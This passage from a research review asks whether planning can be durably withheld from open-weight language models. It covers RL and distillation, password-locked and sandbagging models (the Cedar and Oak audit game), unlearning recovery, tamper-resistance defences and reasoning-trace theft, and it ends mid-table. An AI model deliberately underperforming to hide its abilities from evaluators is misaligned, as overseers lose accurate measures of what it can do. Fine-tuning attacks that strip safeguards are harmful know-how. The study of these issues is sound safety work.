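On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 11% of the gain from distillation. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most controlled, because both reasoning models started from the same version of Qwen2.5. On school arithmetic, the base model scored about 69%. The hybrid scored 95.5% with guidance from the reinforcement-learning model and 78.4% with guidance from DeepSeek's student. Both reasoning models scored over 97% on their own.

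Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the abilities it already has, because it strengthens the model's own attempts. Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher that may use methods the student lacks, so the student has to learn or adapt some of them. The larger students did better as hybrids, perhaps because larger models already have more of the teacher's methods.

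This conclusion has some gaps. On the harder tests, the hybrids of the two largest reinforcement-learning models recovered only 49 to 60% of the gain, so much of the improvement must have another source. Venhoff and colleagues also concede that the low figures for distillation could reflect a weakness in their method of finding directions. The hybrid needs the finished reasoning model to choose when to apply the directions, so it is useful for studying training but cannot replace it.

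The distillation result also seems to conflict with that of Ward and colleagues, whose student learned from 1,000 of R1's traces through a tiny change. But DeepSeek's students learned from 800,000 examples, and the detectors in Ward and colleagues' student could act in every layer, while Venhoff and colleagues added their directions in only one. A small change in the weights may be able to give a model methods that a few fixed directions can't reproduce.

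### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers can look for a latent ability by letting the untrained model try many times. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raises its success rate to 60% makes the model far more useful without producing any solution that it couldn't have found before.

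*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies this test to a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used 29 school arithmetic problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without reinforcement learning. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but much more of the gain came from better formatting of answers. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning helped models that had a few attempts, but that models without it often did better when given many.

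There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites theoretical work showing that it can teach a model to solve parity problems (deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones) in cases where training on next-token prediction would take too much data or computing. In subjects that pretraining barely covered, reinforcement learning has also increased the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. The survey describes the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities as unresolved.

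The success of fine-tuning may depend largely on whether the model already has the component skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the component skills of a task, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. The model scored 36.9% on a test where memorised patterns are little help, compared with 10.5% for a model that learned the combined task by supervised fine-tuning. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. These models also did better on chains of three problems than models trained only on single problems.

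Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the number game Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. A model trained by reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. It first learned balanced solutions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), whose halves can be calculated separately. It learned long chains, in which each step depends on the last, later, and some kinds remained unreliable. A plan is usually a chain like this, so reinforcement learning may extend short plans more slowly than it improves other kinds of problem solving.

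### Hiding a skill behind a password

When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, researchers can't easily tell whether it uncovered an ability or taught one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding skills deliberately. They trained a model to perform well if its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They could then use the model's score with the password as a ceiling when measuring other ways of bringing out the hidden skill.

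For each problem *x*, the training data included two answers, *y*ₛ from a strong model and *y*ᵥᵥ from a weak one. In the notation used for distillation, the loss was

*L* = −log *p*(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*ₛ | password, *x*)

summed over all the problems. The locked models had seven billion parameters, and in the main experiments the weak model for the three long-answer tasks was Pythia-1B, with about one billion. The researchers then tried to restore each skill without using the password, by fine-tuning the model on good answers to problems that they had kept out of the locking data. In most cases those answers came from outside the locked model, since someone trying to restore a hidden skill wouldn't have the model's own best answers.

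| Task | Problems | Source of good answers | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing computer programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
| Competition mathematics, with written reasoning | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Well below the ceiling |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling |

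In the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because longer answers carry more information and are harder to memorise. A choice among four letters contains at most two bits, while a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, each of which can help the model distinguish strong behaviour from weak.

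The models that explained programming mistakes never reached their ceiling when fine-tuned on the reference explanations, however many they saw. They had originally learned the skill through reinforcement learning, which made them better at it than supervised fine-tuning on those explanations could. When the researchers used examples from the strong model instead, performance came very close to the ceiling. Fine-tuning on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far short of their own hidden ability. The quality of the examples can therefore limit how much of an ability comes back, even when the ability is intact.

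#### Unlocking one skill through another

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained a locked model on one type of problem and tested it on others. In mathematics, training on one branch or difficulty level restored its ability in the rest. When a model was locked in both mathematics and programming, training on one restored the other, even if each had a separate password. On MMLU, however, the results varied by subject.

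But training on a type of problem that the researchers had never locked was much less effective. The training apparently has to reverse the model's habit of giving weak answers, so it needs examples from a subject where the model has that habit.

#### When nobody can supply good answers

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, without giving the model good answers to imitate. In the simplest method, the model made 640 attempts, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. They did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, because none of its attempts were good enough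 to learn from.

If a locked model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, its first 640 attempts will include about six successes. If it succeeds once in a million, even 32,000 attempts have only about a 3% chance of including one. Combining reinforcement learning with some supervised fine-tuning on mediocre examples often worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

#### Locks built in from the start

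A lock that a developer adds at the end of training may be unusually easy to undo, since fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, on an artificial task of applying simple functions in sequence. Some models learned the task before they were locked, while others had the lock from the first step of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. Locks were also harder to undo when they were trained with more data.

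These locks were simple rules that depended on a password, and the researchers did not try to make them resist further training. They point out that a skill hidden for other reasons might be less prominent inside the model and harder to bring out. A real model might also explore so little that reinforcement learning never finds the hidden behaviour.

### Later tests with larger models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, reports that *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, also found that a few examples can unlock these models. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a larger test as a contest. One team produced five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests (known as sandbagging), and the other team had to identify those two. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 with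 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the models in the 2024 study.

Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. The team found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar, a model trained to imitate a weaker model's probabilities, and different prompts didn't bring out its full ability. The team then fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer from a Claude model for each test, and it scored higher than it had with its password.

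Cedar sandbagged on many tests, and training it on one usually raised its scores on others. After training on a single example from a science exam, it scored 17 points higher on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The other sandbagging model, Oak, sandbagged only on those challenges, and training it on other tests made almost no difference. Training it on one example from the challenges raised its score by about 35 points, but the team learned this only after the contest because it had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use software tools.

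With its password, Oak improved by only 13 points. The extra 22 points from training could mean that the example taught Oak something new about the challenges. The method may also have inflated the score, because the team trained each model for many passes over its one example and kept the version that did best on the test. Models that weren't hiding anything also improved in some cases, by 10 points on two of the tests, so sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Ordinary models may therefore have some unused ability that nobody deliberately hid.

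*Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning fully restored a strongly locked programming skill in a model with 14 billion parameters, while reinforcement learning alone did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a method that changes a model's internal state while it runs. On eleven password-locked models, the method matches fine-tuning, but it needs a record of the model's internal state when it is performing honestly, and getting that record from these models requires the password. The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) does not need the password. It compares the locked model with the same model after the researchers have written the start of its answer, which requires no training and restores part of the hidden ability.

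The 2026 studies also include models with a second restriction, called circuit breaking, which makes the network's internal representations as well as its answers differ when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting* treats these models as the limit of what its method can handle. Research on restrictions built to survive further training examines how effective such designs can be.

### Facts that come back after unlearning

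Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. They applied an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, such as the years of various 20th-century events, then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess the date of an unrelated one, so if the dates left out of retraining also come back, the model must still have had them.

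They measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

As an invented example, if the unlearned model scores 72% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31% in this example.

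Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, including some from a test of hazardous knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when they strengthened one method so much that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the facts could still be recovered.

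The results differed for facts that the model had learned more recently. The researchers fine-tuned the model on made-up birthdays for invented people, then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing. The researchers suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Any test that teaches a model something and then removes it may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

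*K-Bench* (2026) observes that many unlearning methods treat a model's answers to a set of questions as sufficient evidence of the knowledge it retains. It also notes that methods that intervene only while the model runs may leave the knowledge in place.

### How far this extends to planning

These experiments are good evidence about suppressed planning. If a developer trained a model to plan, trained it to hide the ability and then released the weights, supervised fine-tuning would probably restore much of it. The fine-tuning would need examples of good plans, which open reasoning models could supply. A developer who suppressed planning in every area would probably have produced a model like Cedar, whose planning can largely be restored with examples from one task. If the developer suppressed planning only in dangerous areas, as with Oak, anyone undoing the restriction would need examples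 from those areas, but the model would still be able to plan everywhere else.

Reinforcement learning alone would have more trouble with long plans, because a model that guesses rarely gets one right. In the four-move puzzle, random guessing succeeds once in 81 attempts, so 640 attempts would include about eight successes. With longer puzzles, successes could become too rare to learn from. A developer could start with short puzzles and move to longer ones, and the Countdown results suggest that some of the skill would carry over.

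However, none of the locked skills directly tested planning. Competition mathematics with written reasoning and the hacking challenges come closest, since both require several dependent steps. Taylor and colleagues also included tic-tac-toe, and many models rose to nearly 100% after one example. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the example. That is memorisation, which doesn't count as restoration under the definition used here.

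The only comparison between planning and other reasoning provides weak evidence. *Planning vs Reasoning* (2024) defines planning as how deep a search can go and reasoning as the judgement that guides it. It finds that small changes to the weights, like those Ward and colleagues used, seemed to improve reasoning more than planning. The paper used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is a reason not to assume that planning can be restored as easily as scores on mathematics exams.

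The evidence is much thinner for withheld planning. Every locked model was built to have the skill, so its recovery is little evidence that fine-tuning can produce an ability that was never trained. A control by Deeb and Roger showed that retraining uncovered facts a model had already learned but couldn't create them. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its best score on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

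Unlike a list of unrelated facts, planning involves methods that a model can learn from some puzzles and use on others. Deeb and Roger say that their test can't cover skills for this reason. The work on combining skills suggests that a model that can already do arithmetic, follow rules and compare results has most of what it needs to plan, and that training could teach it to combine these abilities. A developer who wanted to withhold planning securely might then have to withhold some of these abilities too, even though they are useful for nearly everything else.

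A developer also can't easily tell whether a model lacks the ability to plan, since it may have picked up some of that ability in pretraining. The developer could let the model attempt each task many times, or fine-tune it on a handful of examples and see whether it improves on unfamiliar ones. A large improvement would suggest that the ability was already latent. A small improvement would be weaker evidence that it was absent, because the examples might have been poor or the ability well hidden.

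The experiments don't address architectural restrictions, since fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers. They also don't test restrictions on access, since they all required training the model.

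## Can a restriction be made to hold when the weights are public?

Fine-tuning brought back most of the skills and facts that researchers had locked or unlearned, because the networks still contained them. A restriction lasts much longer if the released network never learned the ability. A developer can leave the relevant material out of pretraining, or suppress the ability in one model and then train a new network on that model's outputs. Both methods have worked for narrow subjects such as hazardous biology, against attackers with modest budgets. No published experiment seems to have tried either method on planning, which is harder to separate from everything else a model learns.

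### How researchers measure tamper resistance

In this research, an attacker is anyone who holds the weights and trains the model further to undo a restriction. A claim of tamper resistance means little without the attacker's budget of training steps, data and computing power. In each training step, the learning algorithm processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) gave attackers 500 steps by default. They assumed nobody would spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since such an attacker could train an unrestricted model instead.

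The measurement also includes how much performance the attacker regains. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. An unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the network's internal response to text on the subject, lowered this to 31.2%. After fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 64.9%, so the attacks recovered 86% of the lost points.

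Averaging results across attacks can make a restriction look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one attempt to work. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore attack each model at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and report the most successful attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, search 40 settings for each combination of model and attack.

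An attack can also damage the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition, one attack made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so the resulting model would be of little use. They also cite a review that found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outside teams attack them.

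### Training a released model to resist change

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build resistance into a finished model. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in an ordinary way. It then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how much the attacker gained, and adjusts the original weights to make that attack less successful. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

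λ₁ · average of *L*ₜᵣ(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *L*ᵣₑₜₐᵢₙ(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. The first loss is low when the attacked model still does badly on the restricted subject, and the second is low when the unattacked model still does well on everything else. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two losses.

The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error shoot up in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better, because it led the attacked model to spread its predictions over many possible words. After 750 rounds, the predictions stayed spread out throughout the simulated attacks.

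The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after up to 26 kinds of attack. The last column gives the general knowledge scores of the unprotected model and the TAR model before any attack.

| Restricted subject | Unprotected model | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
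| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Attacks on the TAR model restored only 17% of its lost biology performance. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average, and some attacks still succeeded, especially those that trained only a small set of added parameters or used learning rates unlike those simulated during training. Tamirisa and colleagues think further training against those attacks could make the model resist them.

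Later tests of TAR were less favorable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) and another study from 2025 found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and its ability in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparisons partly because it was also expensive and delicate to train.

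Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest score under attack by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% without the defence. Eight points of that loss came from the model ignoring the required answer format. They then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

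Some defences did help against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned one defence, the score of an attacked Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. So these methods may stop accidental damage or a low-effort attack. But TamperBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model that refuses still has the knowledge to answer. The results are therefore better evidence about suppressed planning than about planning the developer withheld.

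### Leaving the material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never reads about a subject is harder to retrain on that subject. They built a two-stage filter. First, a program searched for words from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two listed words, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and discarded those it judged to be about the hazardous subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the entire filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

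They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, over 8% of the collection. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test of the filtered models' biology knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately and couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

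The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) of training on biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied to already trained models. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject.

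The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and taking around 17 hours on two H200 processors. The researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and that other attacks might work better. They expect data to be harder to obtain than compute, because creating the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test and its accompanying text cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would need scarcer expertise.

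Filtering also did not stop the models from making good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages.

### Training a new network on an altered model

Filtering requires a developer to sort the whole dataset before training. Lee and colleagues looked for an equally durable method that works on a model that has already learned the unwanted ability.

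One experiment shows why changing a model's behaviour isn't enough. Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When both were trained on Korean text again, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had kept the ability even though its outputs no longer showed it, and training a new network on those outputs did not transfer it.

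Because a developer doesn't usually have a perfect English-only model to copy, the researchers used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a new network to match the result. The new network was much harder to retrain in Korean than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen Korean.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partway. Their method, UNDO, sets the starting weights of the student to

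θ = (1 − α) · θₛᵤₚₚᵣₑₛₛₑd + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 (keep the suppressed model) to 1 (keep none of it). The damaged network then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability, but also more of everything else, so repairing the network takes longer. In the English and Korean case, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. In an arithmetic task, α had to reach about 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

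The results were weaker on a real model. UNDO made relearning slower when the team used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little repair training, which used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

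### Confining an ability to removable parameters

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete before release. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version. While training a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers directed what it learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small group of units, then removed those units. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's prediction error on hazardous biology was 0.182 higher than before the removal, compared with 0.032 on general text. But the technique made training inefficient. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on filtered data needed only a fifth of its training to reach roughly the error that a model trained with this technique had at the end.

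Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, greatly reduced this cost with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each restricted subject beside the main part of every layer. For example, the virology module always learns from virology text, while the main part learns from it only some of the time. The main part always learns from general text, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that it works with or without the modules. Deleting a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

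The team used a compute ratio to measure what remained. Suppose a standard model trains for 100,000 steps, and the model without its virology module predicts virology text only as well as the standard model did after 60,000. The compute ratio is 0.6. If the removal works well, the ratio is low on the deleted subject and near 1 on everything else.

With 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), GRAM nearly matched separate models trained on filtered data. GRAM needed only one training run to cover every combination of subjects, while filtering would need a run for each. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. The ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabelled virology into the general data. Roland and colleagues think that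 once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

With both GRAM and filtering, removal became more complete as models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters. However, the attacks were mild. The team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The team also doesn't know how later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the separation.

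### Why planning is harder to take out

All these methods need some way to tell the unwanted material from the rest. This is fairly easy for hazardous biology, which has its own vocabulary and occupies a small share of the text. Planning has no vocabulary of its own and appears in many kinds of text, including proofs, delivery-scheduling programs, recipes, detective stories and accounts of chess games. A solution to the 81-sequence puzzle consists of small sums, and no single line is recognizable as planning. Filtering out words such as "wait" and "but" wouldn't help much, since student models still learned from traces without them.

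O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to expect that filtering training data will fail for planning. Other teams filtered out toxic language, and the resulting models weren't consistently harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Planning is a skill, so it fits neither category exactly, but it resembles the tendencies because examples of it are spread widely.

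Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories about some topics and left out others. Even with perfect labels, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the standard model did after 65% of its training, because those stories share most of their language and structure with other stories. GRAM's result was similar, at 61%. Roland and colleagues list this overlap as their first limitation and say it may make clean separation impossible with any method. Planning probably overlaps with mathematics, programming and storytelling in the same way.

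If a model must be able to reason about plans to predict people, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected, a developer would also have to remove most text about people pursuing goals.

Distillation after unlearning answers this objection better than filtering does, because it doesn't require anyone to find planning in the pretraining text. The developer would need only a small set of planning problems to suppress the ability, and would then train a new network on the altered model's outputs. Lee and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division are procedures that work on new numbers, so the experiment shows that durable removal isn't limited to facts.

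It also seems to be the closest anyone has come to removing a general skill and measuring the damage elsewhere. The unlearning method that worked best left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and a student trained on the RMU model's outputs was also easier to retrain. Even with two clearly separate categories of problem, the methods differed by 18 points on a skill that both were supposed to preserve.

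Planning would be much harder to restrict. A student learns from everything its teacher writes, which is why reasoning distillation works. If the altered model stopped solving puzzles but still wrote well-organised proofs and programs, the new network could learn to plan from those. If the developer suppressed planning there too, the model would lose much of its value but keep the component skills of planning. A user might then spell out a search procedure in the prompt and have the model carry it out in writing, much as the filtered biology models used the passages they were given.

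GRAM's result with missing labels suggests that a developer might need to label only the obvious examples of planning, if a planning module absorbed the rest from unlabelled text. But planning is varied and harder to recognise in text than virology, and nobody has shown that a module could absorb it without also absorbing much of mathematics and programming.

A developer could leave only long written searches, such as the reasoning traces of other models, out of the training data. This is practical because such text is recent and has a recognisable style. But it withholds the part of planning that is easiest to add back, since training on 1,000 traces was enough to bring out the habit of long written search in a capable general model.

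Alternatively, the developer could leave planning alone and remove the knowledge that makes certain plans dangerous. A model that plans well but knows no virology is little help in making a virus, and the biology results apply directly here. But this approach does little about the agents that Cohen and his co-authors want to ban. An agent needs to understand people and computers to deceive its overseers, and a model without that understanding would be useless for most work.

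### The price of teaching planning back

Even if a developer managed to produce a capable model that couldn't plan, anyone with its weights could still train it on another model's reasoning traces.

Some evidence suggests that traces can teach search to a network that lacks it. Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on records of A\* searches, so the models had no latent ability to uncover. Opedal and colleagues trained small Llama models that had produced almost no correct proofs beforehand. But both experiments taught narrow kinds of search on artificial problems, and a model that can search a set of logical rules may still be unable to plan a month's work.

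A shortage of data protects a filtered biology model, but an attacker trying to restore planning would face almost no such shortage. A simple program can generate puzzles, solve them and write out the search, and open-weight reasoning models can supply traces for less tidy problems. An attacker who can check plans automatically could also use reinforcement learning.

The filtered biology models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its students on about 14 times as many, which would cost roughly 11,000 dollars for the 32-billion-parameter student. So an ordinary budget for reasoning distillation is far larger than any these teams tested. This doesn't show that such a budget would be enough, because biology and planning may take very different amounts of text to learn.

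For a student without latent planning ability, the cost of adding it lies between the 14 dollars of computing that brought out existing reasoning and the cost of pretraining a new model, and current experiments can't narrow that range much. A direct test would follow the design of O'Brien and colleagues by training two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered out planning. Researchers would give both the same reasoning traces and record how many each needs to reach the same score on disguised puzzles and long plans. If the filtered model needed only a few times as many, the restriction would barely hinder an attacker. Researchers would also have to compare the two models on mathematics, programming and ordinary writing before the extra training, because a large gap might mean that the filter had made the model worse in general.

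## Does hiding a model's reasoning stop others from copying it?

Many of the strongest models that could teach planning to a restricted model are closed, and their owners hide the reasoning traces. Hiding the traces makes copying harder but so far hasn't prevented it. A student model can learn something from the visible output alone, and a second model can use that output to generate reasoning that is useful for training. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a rival had recovered hidden traces, and OpenAI reported a large attempt to do the same. Both companies have since tightened their defences, possibly enough to slow some competitors.

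### What users see

A user of a closed reasoning model normally sees its final answer, a summary of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools, such as the commands it runs and the results that come back. The company withholds the full reasoning trace, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had a median length of about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the reasoning they summarised.

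OpenAI also sends the user's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In the summer of 2026, outsiders found ways to make models reveal some of this hidden text.

In the 81-sequence puzzle, the user would see the final plan, "double, subtract 3, double, subtract 3", and perhaps a summary mentioning a sequence that overshot. The hidden trace would contain the whole search, including all the sums, the sequences that failed and where the model abandoned each one. A student trained on answers could learn which moves tend to work, but would see no examples of comparing alternatives.

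Hiding a model's reasoning protects less when the model works through a problem by using tools than when it works out the whole plan before it acts. For example, a model that breaks into a test network by trying one command, reading the error and trying another does part of its search where others can see it.

### OpenAI's experiment with two students

OpenAI has tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps others copy it. It trained two copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy trained on the teacher's exact traces, and the other trained on the answers, summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. OpenAI then gave both students further reinforcement learning and measured their cyber skills.

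After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the largest inference budget (the amount of computing a model may use to answer) that OpenAI tried. With less computing, the other student did better, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, an account of the study in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says only that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

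OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills. The first result supports that. The second suggests that a copier who can do some reinforcement learning may lose little by not seeing the traces, unless the student model can use a lot of computing power on each problem. That exception could matter, because someone attempting a difficult attack would probably give the model as much computing power as possible.

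Answer length may explain OpenAI's result. Students trained on long traces tend to write long answers, and in *Solving Without Stopping* many of a small student's answers ran out of space before they were finished. Such a student would gain most from a large budget and lose most under a small one. The visible-output student would have learned a shorter way of working, which reinforcement learning could then have improved. This would fit the reported pattern, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't rule out other explanations.

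The experiment is limited evidence about planning. It measured cyber skills, which involve planning but also a lot of specific knowledge. OpenAI ran it internally and has a commercial reason to keep its traces private, and no outside team has checked the result. The student was also a pretrained model that probably already had much of the necessary ability, so reinforcement learning could make up for the missing traces more easily than in a student that had never learned to plan. The exact traces could be much more useful for a model whose developer withheld planning.

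### Training on reconstructed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether a model can be copied without its real reasoning traces. They trained a helper model to write plausible reasoning for a question and its visible answer, then trained students on this invented reasoning. The helper had learned from an open reasoning model, either R1 or the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 10,000 questions. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which had reasoning training.

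The table gives the students' scores, in percent, on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| What the student trained on | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original student) | 42.1 | 71.2 | 16.6 | 28.3 |
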